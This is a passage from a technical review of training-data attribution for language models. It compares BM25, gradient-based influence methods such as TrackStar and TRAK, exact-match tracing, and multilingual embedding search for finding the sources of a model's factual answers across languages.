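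Training on more parallel text, in which the same sentences appear in several languages, did not help either. Training on 235 million tokens of it before any post-training lowered accuracy on the trained languages by 7.5 points in OLMo 2 and 8.8 points in Qwen 2.5. Von Rad and colleagues think this training disrupted how the models generate answers, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell less.

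They did not withhold any fact from any language, so a model that answers more questions in Arabic after post-training may be drawing on English text, or on Arabic text that it previously failed to use. The gains in new languages show that the models learned more than the answer format in each trained language, but not where the facts came from.

### Comparing transfer with influence

In the influence experiment, English passages had almost no effect on Korean and Turkish answers in a model with 810 million parameters, but they had more effect in larger models. The Persian model had 572 million parameters, so if the trend holds for Persian, it should show little transfer. The 12-point gain is, if anything, larger than expected from the influence scores. The two studies seem to conflict only if the Persian model is compared with a model of 52 billion parameters.

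There is more tension at larger sizes, where transfer scores flatten beyond about 12 to 14 billion parameters but cross-lingual influence kept growing up to 52 billion. One possible reason is that influence measures a change in log-probability, which need not change the model's top answer. Let $c$ be the correct answer and $r$ the wrong answer that the model prefers. Further training changes the preference only if

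$$\Delta\log p(c)-\Delta\log p(r)\;>\;\log p(r)-\log p(c)$$

where the right-hand side is the lead that the wrong answer had before. For example, suppose a model asked in Persian where Einstein died gives "Princeton" a probability of 2% and "Berlin" 10%, a lead of about 1.6. If English text raises the log-probability of "Princeton" by 1, its probability grows to 5.4%. That would be a very large influence, but the model would still answer "Berlin". And since English text about Einstein often mentions Berlin too, it could raise both.

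The Persian study partly tests this, because it also measured how similarly each model ranked all five candidates in the two languages. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the English-only model scored 4.4, the model trained on text without the subjects 14.6 and the model trained on the complete text 24.8. Half of the increase remained without the subjects, a slightly larger share than for top answers. This fits the idea that some transfer changes a model's preferences without changing its answer, but the difference is small and the ranking also covers facts that the model did not know in English. No one has compared influence scores with top answers on the same withheld facts.

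The methods also differ in what text the model had already been trained on. An influence score estimates the effect of adding one more English passage when the model may already have been trained on many Korean passages about water. The removal study tests whether English text is enough when there is no Persian text about the subject. English text might have an effect only when text in the second language links the two spellings of a name. The higher accuracy with the complete Persian text is consistent with this, but the model could also have learned the facts directly from that text, and the study can't separate these explanations.

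A fact's frequency probably matters too. The composition of water is far better known than most facts in either transfer test. In the Persian study, transfer rose with a fact's frequency in English, but the influence experiment had only one factual query, so it could not test this.

The evidence on language pairs comes mainly from ECLeKTic, where a shared script clearly helped. But script cannot explain the whole difference from the influence experiment, because English text also gained influence on answers in Korean, which has its own alphabet. It is unknown whether English transfers less well to Persian than to Korean or Turkish.

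The order of training may also matter. The Persian model learned English first and Persian later, whereas developers usually mix languages from the start. In the experiments with artificial languages, early training determined whether a model represented two languages alike, so Persian may have been harder to connect to English because it was added late. This is conjecture, since none of these studies varied the order. The effect of model size has not been strictly tested either, because the comparisons across sizes use models whose developers withheld nothing from the training text.

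## Does word-matching search remain a good baseline as models grow?

BM25 is still a strong baseline for finding English text that states a fact, because such text usually contains the same names as the question. It is much worse at finding the text that affects a model's answer. In a search of the whole training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, the texts that BM25 found raised the probability of the right answer less than half as much as those found by a gradient method. BM25 also ranks texts the same way for every model, so its score on a benchmark can't show whether larger models draw more on text that shares few words with the question.

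### A benchmark with small candidate sets

BM25's reputation in this field goes back to FTRACE, a benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues built to test attribution methods. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters, on about 1.6 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from encyclopedia sentences. A typical query was "Mishal Husain works for", with "BBC" as the completion. An attribution method had to rank training sentences that state the fact above those that don't. The main comparison used only facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning.

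Calculating gradients for every training example would have been too slow, since even a few hundred took about 15 minutes per query. Each query therefore had its own small candidate set, made up of all the sentences that state the fact, BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 chosen at random.

These sets favour the gradient methods because they contain far fewer competing candidates than a full search. They don't help BM25, because they already include all of its top results. A method that loses to BM25 on such a set would therefore also lose in a full search, but beating BM25 on the set doesn't guarantee beating it in a full search. The difference can be large, as when TRAK's performance collapsed after it moved from a small pool to 19.6 million sentences.

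The table compares BM25 with TracIn and a method that retrieves texts producing similar activity inside the model. The last two columns come from a second part of the benchmark, which uses invented facts. Precision is the share of the top ten results that state the fact.

| Method | MRR, real facts | Recall@10, real facts | MRR, invented facts | Precision, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 60.9% | 0.877 | 52.0% |
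| TracIn, during fine-tuning | 0.486 | 56.0% | 1.000 | 99.5% |
| TracIn, during pretraining | 0.624 | 57.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Similar activity, after fine-tuning | 0.643 | 57.9% | 0.996 | 97.1% |

On real facts, BM25 had the highest MRR even though the researchers used its default settings and tuned the other methods extensively. A combination of TracIn and activity similarity matched BM25's recall@10 of 61.7%.

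TracIn did better with weights saved during pretraining than with weights from the training that taught the model the answers, even though the model could not yet answer these queries during pretraining. A ranking from the earlier weights can hardly depend on how the model later learned the facts, so it probably reflects a more general similarity between texts. Both model-based methods also worked best when they used only the embedding layer, which is the closest to the words. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the similar-activity method succeeds largely by matching words. The best versions of both methods may therefore have been doing something similar to BM25.

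The result reverses on the invented facts. Each entity was a number with four spellings, such as "entity-4", "4-entity", "entity-IV" and "IV-entity", and each relation had two phrasings. This version of BM25 splits text only at spaces, so it treats the four spellings as unrelated words. It still usually ranked a correct sentence first, because each fact had dozens of them and some repeated the query's spelling. But almost half of its top ten were wrong, while nearly all of TracIn's were right. The four spellings are the closest the benchmark comes to a name written in two scripts. However, wording may not explain the whole reversal, because the model could not have learned any invented fact before fine-tuning, which removed a second handicap for TracIn.

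### How TrackStar scores a text

Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, needs no candidate sets. It compares each query with every passage in C4, the 365 million English web passages on which they trained their three models. Like influence functions, it starts from the gradient of the loss, which it computes on only the completion for a query and on every token for a passage. TrackStar then corrects the gradient in four steps.

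Some weights have large gradients on almost any text and would dominate the comparison, so TrackStar divides each weight's gradient by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is a running estimate of that weight's average squared gradient. The training program already keeps this estimate.

Next, it compresses the result. It gathers the gradients into 16 blocks, each covering either the attention weights or the MLP weights of a few neighbouring layers. If $W$ is the table of gradients in one block, TrackStar multiplies it on both sides by tables of random numbers:

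$$P_0\,W\,P_1^\top$$

The product has 64 rows and 64 columns, and the 16 blocks together give the 65,536 numbers kept for each passage. The random tables don't depend on the query, so each passage needs processing only once and its stored numbers work for any query. All of C4 needs about 24 trillion numbers, so the index takes up 87 terabytes.

The third step corrects for curvature. TrackStar estimates one curvature matrix from the training passages and another from the test queries, and mixes them:

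$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$$

On C4, $\lambda$ is 0.99. Many queries share a template, such as "is located in the following country", so their gradients share a large component. Without the mixture, passages that merely resemble the template tend to rank high. Including the queries in the mixture shrinks roughly the 1,000 most prominent directions in their gradients. BM25 similarly gives common words less weight. On Wikipedia sentences, the mixture raised the MRR from 0.295 to 0.365.

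Finally, TrackStar scales every corrected gradient to length 1. If $P$ stands for the whole compression step, the corrected gradient and the score are

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{G(z_m)\cdot G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z_m)\rVert\,\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}$$

Applying $R^{-1/2}$ to both texts has the same effect as placing $R^{-1}$ between them, as in the influence formula. The scaling made the most difference. Adding it to a plain product of gradients raised the MRR on Wikipedia sentences from 0.064 to 0.266.

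### Results for the largest model

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts of 97 kinds, chosen so that rare and common facts were about equally represented. They first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, which included an average of 2.5 sentences stating each fact, and then searched all of C4. They also tested Gecko, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Like BM25, Gecko does not use the language model under study. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

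| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Recall@10, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were far better at finding statements of a fact, and TrackStar was far better at finding text that changed the answer. The second result also held without averaging over ten texts. Training the model on only the top Wikipedia sentence for each fact raised the probability of the answer by 1.90% with TrackStar's top sentence and by 0.81% with BM25's. Still, the tail-patch score somewhat favours gradient methods, as explained earlier.

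The labels on the Wikipedia sentences give BM25 an advantage because a sentence counted as stating a fact only if it contained a recognised name for both entities. "She was born in Warsaw" would not count, even in an article about Marie Curie. On C4, a language model judged the passages three sentences at a time, so it could accept such a sentence when the previous one named her. BM25 still won on C4, so the labels can't fully explain its lead.

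BM25 seems to depend much more on the names than on the wording around them. Chang and colleagues rewrote all their templates twice, once with shorter phrases, such as "was born in", and once with the subject moved away from the start, as in "The birthplace of". BM25's MRR on the Wikipedia sentences stayed between 0.592 and 0.617. TrackStar's fell from 0.365 to 0.331 and 0.299 in the two rewritten versions, so word matching was less sensitive to rewording than the gradient method on this test.

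### Influential texts that don't state the fact

Despite TrackStar's low MRR, many of the passages it retrieved could plausibly support the answer without stating the fact, as the passage about a birth in Amsterdam does for a question about someone's native language. Chang and colleagues list the top passage for each query in a random sample, and these passages show several ways a text can help.

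| Query and answer | Top passage | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| Lars Johansson speaks Swedish | Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849, and his wife | Similar names suggest a nationality |
| Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris | Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec turns a film into animated images | A French first name |
| Thompson River is in Canada | A Thompson River painter who admires the Canadian First Nations | The place and the country appear together |
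| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney | Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | The same relation between other names |

The Gerlaw passage contains the query's phrase "is named after" but neither of its entities. It could teach a model that places are often named after people, which would make "Disney" easy to guess from "Disneyland". BM25 would rank the passage low because the shared phrase consists of common words.

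Even at 8 billion parameters, the passages with the most influence on a simple fact usually shared a name, or part of one, with the query. Across all queries, 62% of the passages in TrackStar's top ten contained at least part of the answer. BM25 misses many of these influential passages because it ranks passages that contain both full names higher.

A search that starts from the model's own answer can also explain its mistakes. For 1,592 of the facts, the 8-billion-parameter model gave an answer that the benchmark marked as wrong. When Chang and colleagues searched for the sources of those answers, they found at least one supporting passage in the top ten for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were right. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor where the benchmark expected "comedian", and the top passage describes him as an actor, director and writer. BM25 could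 also search for the model's wrong answer, but it can't show whether the model relied on a supporting passage or guessed from a name.

### How entailment can rise while overlap falls

TrackStar's MRR on the Wikipedia sentences rose with the number of parameters and training tokens. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. The trend is unlikely to be a side effect of larger models answering more questions correctly, because the largest model's MRR was slightly lower for facts it answered correctly (0.358) than for the rest (0.379). Compressing each text to 65,536 numbers may hide part of the trend, because keeping more would have added little for the two smaller models, but the largest model's scores were still improving at that point.

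A less noisy gradient could also produce a higher MRR. If a small model represents two obscure people almost identically, its gradients can't distinguish text about one from text about the other. The ranking would then improve with size because larger models separate names better. This might also change what the model learns from each text, but the ranking alone doesn't show that.

The result seems to contradict Grosse and colleagues, who found that the most influential texts share fewer words with the query in larger models. But stating a fact and sharing words with a question are separate properties:

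| | Shares names with the query | Shares few or no words |
|---|---|---|
| **States the fact** | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | The discoverer of polonium came into the world in the Polish capital |
| **Does not state it** | Marie Curie was born to two teachers | Many scientists of that period moved to France |

A model could move from the lower left of this table to the upper right as it grew. Its influential texts would then state the fact more often and share fewer words with the query.

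The Wikipedia test can't confirm that this happens, because it counted a sentence as stating the fact only if the sentence contained both names. The rising MRR can only reflect a move towards the upper left, for instance from text about another person called Alemayehu to text about the right one. So for simple facts, influential text may share more names with the query as models grow. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which was clearest for long answers from an AI assistant and much weaker for facts. The most direct test would be to count the words that queries share with influential texts at each model size, which neither group of researchers did.

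The comparison covers only English. C4 is an English collection, and the facts use English names. The corpus did not include statements of the facts in Korean, for example, and the Wikipedia labels would not have matched them if it had. BM25's MRR of 0.687 therefore applies only to the kind of text on which it works best.

### Changing the names

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove BM25's advantage. In their benchmark's factual task, an attribution method must find the evidence for a fact in a collection that also contains unrelated text. They changed entities in the evidence to related but wrong ones, for example replacing Microsoft with Google. The altered text is coherent but false, and it shares fewer words with the query.

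Each cell in the table gives the recall@50 and then the MRR that they report. Recall@50 here must mean the share of all the supporting texts that appear in the top 50, because if it meant the share of queries with at least one such text there, it could hardly be lower than the MRR. "Gradient similarity" is the dot product of two gradients after scaling both to length 1, and LESS adds a correction based on the optimizer, much as TrackStar does.

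| Method | Pythia, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 / 0.771 | 0.236 / 0.683 | 0.313 / 0.826 |
| Similar activity | 0.376 / 0.790 | 0.552 / 0.758 | 0.625 / 0.965 |
| Gradient product | 0.466 / 0.768 | 0.465 / 0.786 | 0.226 / 0.303 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.493 / 0.836 | 0.584 / 0.839 | 0.626 / 0.970 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 / 0.766 | 0.485 / 0.881 | Too costly |
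| LESS | 0.500 / 0.772 | 0.573 / 0.807 | 0.491 / 0.991 |

Gradient similarity beat BM25 on both measures with all three models, but the results don't fully support Jiao and colleagues' claim that attribution methods "consistently" outperform the baselines. With the largest model, the plain gradient product did much worse than BM25, and similar activity did almost as well as gradient similarity without using gradients. With Pythia, BM25's MRR was also slightly higher than EK-FAC's.

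BM25's MRR stayed high even though its recall was low. It usually ranked one supporting text near the top, as it did with the invented facts in FTRACE, but missed most of the others. That might be enough for someone who wants a single statement of a fact, but not for someone who wants all the texts behind an answer.

In the last two columns, most scores are higher for the 8-billion-parameter model. BM25's MRR also rises, from 0.683 to 0.826, although BM25 doesn't use the model. The texts, the queries or the way of splitting them into words must therefore have differed between the columns. Part of the other methods' improvement could come from this difference rather than from model size.

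### Invented functions and routing rules

The benchmarks give conflicting results for BM25, but they also differ in their texts, queries and tasks, so it is hard to tell why. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that let them change one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented knowledge.

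The first kind consisted of functions that always return the same value. A training document could be a tutorial, a cheat sheet or a set of software tests for one function. The query had the form "The output of f2(67) is", and the researchers excluded the phrase "the output of" and the numbers from 1 to 100 from every document describing a function. The second kind consisted of rules for sorting objects. The documents for one rule described suitcases, some with a red strap, and whether each went to a queue called Birch or one called Cedar. The query was about where to send a valise with a new combination of properties, and the word "valise" never appeared in the training text.

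For a fact with $N$ supporting documents, the score was the share of those documents that appeared in the top $N$ results. Most gradient methods did badly, at least in their usual form. On the functions, TRAK scored about 90% when each fact had one document but less than 10% when each had 50, while EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. None of the other gradient methods reached 35%. On the sorting rules, none exceeded 32%.

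BM25 did well throughout, although the queries and documents shared little except a few distinctive words. The function's name appears in the query and in every document about that function. Property words such as "red strap" also connect a query about a valise with documents about suitcases. In one version of the test, the researchers added false leads that copied the query's exact wording but named another function. These hurt TRAK and EK-FAC, but BM25 remained strong. If 10 of 1,000 texts contain the function's name and 500 contain "output", the BM25 formula given earlier assigns the name a weight of about 4.6 and "output" only 0.7. BM25 can therefore still find the right documents after a thorough change of wording, provided that one rare word stays the same.

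### Why the gradient methods failed

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods add up gradients across a document's tokens. Documents averaged more than 200 tokens, but only a few of those stated the fact. By the end of fine-tuning, the model predicted those few with near certainty, so their gradients were close to zero. Less predictable words unrelated to the query therefore dominated the total.

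Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The usual loss is $-\log p$. The researchers replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient points in the same direction but has a different size:

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=(1-p)\;\nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor $1-p$ is close to zero for tokens that the model has learned well, which is the saturation described earlier. Log-odds remove this factor. The researchers also scored each document by only its highest-scoring tokens, often the top ten, instead of averaging over all tokens.

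The two changes worked best together. In one test with 50 documents per function and false leads, the plain gradient product found 1% of the right documents. Using only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and combining the two raised it to 100%. On average across all the tests, the combination improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

So a gradient method can lose to BM25 even when its token scores contain enough information to find the right text. This weakens one explanation for why BM25 wins on the older benchmarks, which is that the documents that state a fact have little to do with what the model learned. However, using log-odds also changes what the score measures. Training once more on a text that the model has fully learned would have little effect, and the usual loss reflects that correctly. Log-odds still give such a text a high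 score, which is more useful for finding where a fact came from than for predicting the effect of further training.

A retraining test supports this. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents from FTRACE's real-fact data and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 40% if they chose them with TRAK and log-odds, compared with 8% for ordinary TRAK. Adding log-odds and the top-token rule to EK-FAC increased the fall from 30% to 46%. So the documents with high log-odds scores had contributed more to the model learning the facts.

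These results come from fine-tuning, not pretraining, and the new benchmark covers only one model size and single-token answers. The benchmark's fine-tuning also damaged the model, lowering its accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%. The version of TrackStar in the comparison left out the optimizer correction and the mixed curvature matrix, so its low score is not a fair measure of the original method.

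### What a win for BM25 shows

The next table brings together the MRR from four of these tests. The scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Names in the query and the supporting text | BM25 | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, real facts | Usually the same | 0.776 | 0.624 |
| Chang and colleagues, C4 | Usually the same | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, invented facts | Often spelled differently | 0.877 | 1.000 |
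| Jiao and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Changed in the supporting text | 0.826 | 0.991 |

BM25 won where the names usually matched and lost where the researchers had altered them. Other differences between the tests may have contributed, especially the size of the collection and whether the model learned the facts in pretraining or fine-tuning. The new benchmark also suggests that matching words matter, since BM25 did well there when little more than a name or a few property words connected the query to the document.

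A win for BM25 therefore shows mainly that the supporting texts contain rare words from the query, which doesn't establish that the model learned the fact from those texts. The result is still useful, because supporting texts often do contain such words for English facts about named people and places, and BM25 takes very little compute. Yu and colleagues ranked 500 documents with BM25 in about five seconds on an ordinary processor, while EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods together took nearly three hours on a GPU.

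It also can't show any effect of model size, since the ranking doesn't depend on the model. BM25's tail-patch score as a share of TrackStar's, calculated for each model size, would be more informative. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share was 39% on C4 and 46% on the Wikipedia sentences. If the share fell steadily as models grew, an increasing proportion of the influence would come from text that BM25 ranks too low. Chang and colleagues report BM25's tail-patch score only for their largest model, so the trend is unknown.

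### Filtering by shared words first

To save computation, researchers often use BM25 to select a few thousand candidates and calculate influence only for those. The final ranking may look as if it came from the model, but it can contain only texts that BM25 selected. Grosse and colleagues avoided this shortcut because it would miss influential passages in other languages. None of the four studies above measured how much such a filter misses, but its effect on a comparison of model sizes can be inferred from how it works.

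Suppose that 95 of the 100 most influential passages for a small model share a rare word with the query, but only 60 do for a large one. If the filter keeps only passages with such a word, it removes 5 passages from the first list and 40 from the second. Less influential passages that pass the filter replace them, so both lists still have 100 entries. The researcher then finds that every passage shares a rare word with the query at both sizes, and misses the drop from 95 to 60 that the comparison was meant to detect.

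A looser filter helps only up to a point. BM25 gives a score of zero to any passage that shares no words with the query, so a Korean statement of the fact gets the same score as a Korean recipe. Enlarging the candidate list from 10,000 to 100,000 would mostly add English passages that contain one or two of the query's more common words.

FTRACE's candidate sets have a different weakness. An influential text that neither states the fact nor shares words with the query is included only by chance or because it has the same answer. BM25 can't exclude sentences labelled as stating the fact, since the sets include all of them, however they are worded.

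Adding random passages gives a partial check on what a filter has missed, but the sample would have to be very large. If the filter misses 40 influential passages in a corpus of 10 million, a random sample of 100,000 would contain 0.4 of them on average, so most samples would contain none. Searching the whole corpus avoids the problem but requires calculating a gradient for every passage and storing the results.

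## How can one find a source written in another language or other words?

An investigator can find candidate sources in other languages or wordings by searching for translated words or comparing multilingual embeddings. A reader or a second language model then checks which candidates state the fact. These steps can match a Korean passage to an English question, but they can't show that the model learned from the passage, so the investigator uses influence scores and further training to test its effect on the answer. Any step can miss the source, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no source exists, unless the investigator knows how often such a search succeeds when there is one.

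### Translating the query

Suppose a model completes "The potter Lee Jung-hee was born in" with "Gangneung", a city in South Korea. The potter is invented for this example. The fact appears only once in the training corpus, in the Korean sentence 강릉에서 태어난 도예가 이정희가 전시회를 열었다 ("The potter Lee Jung-hee, who was born in Gangneung, opened an exhibition").

The first step is to translate the query and list the spellings of each name. The investigator doesn't know in advance that the source is Korean, so they need to translate the query into every language that makes up a sizeable part of the corpus. The potter's name is 이정희 in Korean, but English texts might also spell it Lee Jeong-hui, Lee Junghee or Yi Chŏnghŭi. Older texts call the city Kangnung, and Chinese texts call it 江陵. Converting a name from Latin letters back to Korean is riskier, because "Jung" can stand for either 정 or 중, and a wrong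 choice makes every later word search miss the name. A list of spellings also won't find a passage that describes the potter without giving the name. This step takes a few minutes per language, plus a check by someone who reads the language.

The second step is to run BM25 on each version, which takes seconds once there is an index. Even a correct translation can miss the source. A natural Korean version of the query is 도예가 이정희는 강릉에서 태어났다. If the program splits text at spaces, this shares the words for "potter" and "in Gangneung" with the source but not the potter's name, because Korean attaches particles to nouns and the name ends in 는 in the query but 가 in the source. The name is probably the rarest word, so it would have added the most to the score. Separating particles from nouns solves this problem.

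Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, measured how often BM25 ranked the relevant document in the top ten without any translation. For English queries on three collections, the rates were 0%, 0% and 7.1% with Chinese documents, and 31.4%, 29.8% and 76.3% with Spanish documents. The Spanish rates were higher presumably because more names and words keep their spelling.

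Translating all the documents into English restored much of BM25's performance for English queries, but not for queries in other languages. This would also work for the potter, but it would require translating hundreds of millions of passages instead of one question. Goworek and colleagues avoided translating queries because a live search engine may misidentify a query's language and has to answer quickly. Someone tracing a single English answer has neither problem.

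### Exact matches

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from the model's answer and looks for parts of it that occur word for word in the training data. It covers 4.6 trillion tokens, the full training data of an open 32-billion-parameter model. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also occur in the training data. The index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a run is like looking up a word in a dictionary.
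2. Multiply the overall frequencies of the tokens in each run, and keep the runs with the lowest products. These tend to be long or contain rare words. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the program keeps $\lceil 0.05L\rceil$ runs.
3. Retrieve up to ten passages that contain each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the answer together as the query.

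In a test on 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens, which means about 23 runs per answer. The first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. The index needs 40 terabytes of fast disk but no GPU.

In the potter example, OLMoTrace might return English passages about other people born in Gangneung. It could not return the Korean sentence, because that sentence shares no run of tokens with the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

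Exact matching also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed item, OLMoTrace beat a method that compares sets of short fingerprints. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its MRR was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that method's, because the new names broke each snippet into short runs that many documents share.

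*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) loosens the matching by representing words as vectors and letting the search replace, insert or delete some of them. It still searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. The looser matching should help find a sentence that uses "native" instead of "born", but it should help less with one that is structured quite differently.

Overlap checks can miss most reworded text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used embedding search to look for reworded benchmark problems in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. They found at least one reworded version of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest tasks, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of simpler programming tasks. They then applied the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data. The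 best filter removed 6.5% of the reworded CodeForces problems, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the reworded MBPP problems. These percentages leave out any reworded problems that the embedding search also missed.

### Searching by meaning

The third step is to search with a multilingual embedding model, which works like Gecko but ideally gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors even across languages. The choice of model strongly affects the results. The table shows how often the relevant document reached the top 100 in Goworek and colleagues' three collections, averaged over all language pairs.

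| Embedding model | CLIRMatrix | mMARCO | Large-Scale CLIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 1.0% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| mmBERT | 6.0% | 12.1% | 30.3% |
| LaBSE | 21.4% | 65.2% | 93.5% |
| Multilingual-E5 | 48.3% | 77.5% | 93.8% |
| Nomic | 82.6% | 88.6% | 98.3% |

XLM-R learned from text in 100 languages but had no training in search. Its scores rose to 21.2%, 77.1% and 96.0% when Goworek and colleagues fine-tuned it on matching queries and documents, so a model trained only on text in many languages is a poor search tool.

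These collections are much smaller than a training corpus. The mMARCO pool held 7,433 documents, so the top 100 results cover 1.3% of it. The same share of C4 would be 4.9 million passages.

Korean may also be harder than average. In cross-lingual tests from *PosIR* (2026), one multilingual model scored about 33 out of 100 for Korean and between 44 and 54 for six European languages.

Embedding models also tend to favour documents in the language of the query. Goworek and colleagues found this preference to be almost as strong in multilingual-E5 as in BM25, and *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) found it in a pool with equal amounts of text in each language. Rerankers, which reorder the first results, can have the same preference. In *All Languages Matter* (2026), about 60% of the documents one reranker selected were in English or the language of the query. In a mostly English corpus, English passages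 about other Korean potters could easily fill the top 100.

The simplest remedy is to search each language separately and take the top 100 passages from each, so that Korean passages are ranked only against one another. This requires a language label for every passage. The method in *SHIFT* (2026) also requires these labels. It subtracts from each document's vector an estimate of the difference between the document's language and the query's. The investigator can also mix the vectors of the Korean and English versions of the query. *When Does Mixing Help?* (2026) reports that adding English to a non-English query improves searches for non-English documents.

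A reranker only reorders the results of the first search, so it can't find a source that search missed. In one of Goworek and colleagues' tests, a reranker raised the share of Chinese documents in the top ten from 0% to 91%. But it reordered BM25's top 100, and whenever the relevant document was not among them, the researchers inserted it at rank 100, which would not happen in a real search.

Embedding the corpus takes a lot of computation, but the resulting index can be used for any number of queries. Spiesberger and colleagues took about two days on eight H100 GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. At that rate, embedding all of the pretraining data could take up to 200 days on the same GPUs. The vectors need far less storage than gradients. At 1,000 two-byte numbers per passage, 365 million passages would take up about 0.7 terabytes, compared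 with 87 terabytes for TrackStar.

Reading well down the list of matches also helps. A reworded version was the top match for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had one among their top 100 matches in at least one of the training datasets.

### Judging the candidates

With 100 candidates from each of 20 languages, the investigator has 2,000 passages to check. The fourth step is to have a language model judge which of them state or imply the fact. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge with their own labels on 190 pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Among the pairs they had labelled as subsets, meaning partial matches, it missed 16.5% for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces.

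If a judge of facts wrongly accepted passages at the same rate, it would let through about 110 wrong passages along with the Korean sentence. A person or a stronger model would then have to read those. Spiesberger and colleagues used a stronger model for a second pass, which takes little compute because so few pairs remain.

A judge may also be less accurate in Korean than in English, so its error rate in English may not hold for Korean. For example, Korean newspapers often describe someone as 강릉 출신, "from Gangneung", which can mean that the person grew up there. A judge that treats this as "born in Gangneung" would accept a passage that only suggests the person's birthplace.

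### Scoring translations by influence

The fifth step is to calculate the influence of the remaining candidates on the English answer. This is cheap for a few dozen passages, but it helps only if a translation scores higher than unrelated text. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, tested this in an experiment published in September 2026. They approximated the effect that one training step on a text has on the log-probability of another text's tokens. For one token in each text, the approximation is

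$$\eta\,(d\cdot d')(h_L\cdot h'_L)\;+\;\eta\,(W^\top d)\cdot(W^\top d')\left(\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}h_\ell\cdot h'_\ell+\kappa\right)$$

As before, $\eta$ is the step size, and $d$ and $d'$ are the error signals at the output. $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix, $h_\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ are the model's internal states at layer $\ell$, and $\kappa$ is the number of tokens the two contexts share.

The first term, direct token alignment, is the output layer's product of input and error similarity, described earlier. The second term adds the coupling through the rest of the network. It converts the error signals into the model's internal space before comparing them, so two different tokens can still support each other. For example, suppose that "Gangneung" and "강릉" were single tokens and that the model gave both a very low probability. The product $d\cdot d'$ would be close to 0. But if the two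 tokens' rows in $W$ had length 1 and a similarity of 0.5, the converted errors would have a product of about 0.5. The approximation assumes that the error signal reaches every lower layer unchanged, so it needs no gradients.

Ren and colleagues tested the methods on 50 English problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 40 biology and medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They translated each into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish and pooled the translations, which gave 200 candidates for GSM8K and 160 for MMLU. Each method ranked the pool for every English problem or question. Accuracy is the share of the top four candidates that were translations of it.

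Each table cell gives accuracy on MMLU, then on GSM8K. The "Averaged states" method compares the model's own final-layer activity instead of using a purpose-built search model. HyperINF and DataInf approximate influence functions.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2.5% / 2.0% | 2.5% / 2.0% | 2.5% / 2.0% |
| Averaged states | 12.5% / 8.5% | 13.1% / 15.0% | 47.5% / 37.0% |
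| DataInf | 41.9% / 7.0% | 13.8% / 11.5% | 31.3% / 17.5% |
| LESS | 46.9% / 14.0% | 18.8% / 14.0% | 31.9% / 35.5% |
| HyperINF | 69.4% / 37.0% | 35.6% / 45.0% | 60.6% / 64.5% |
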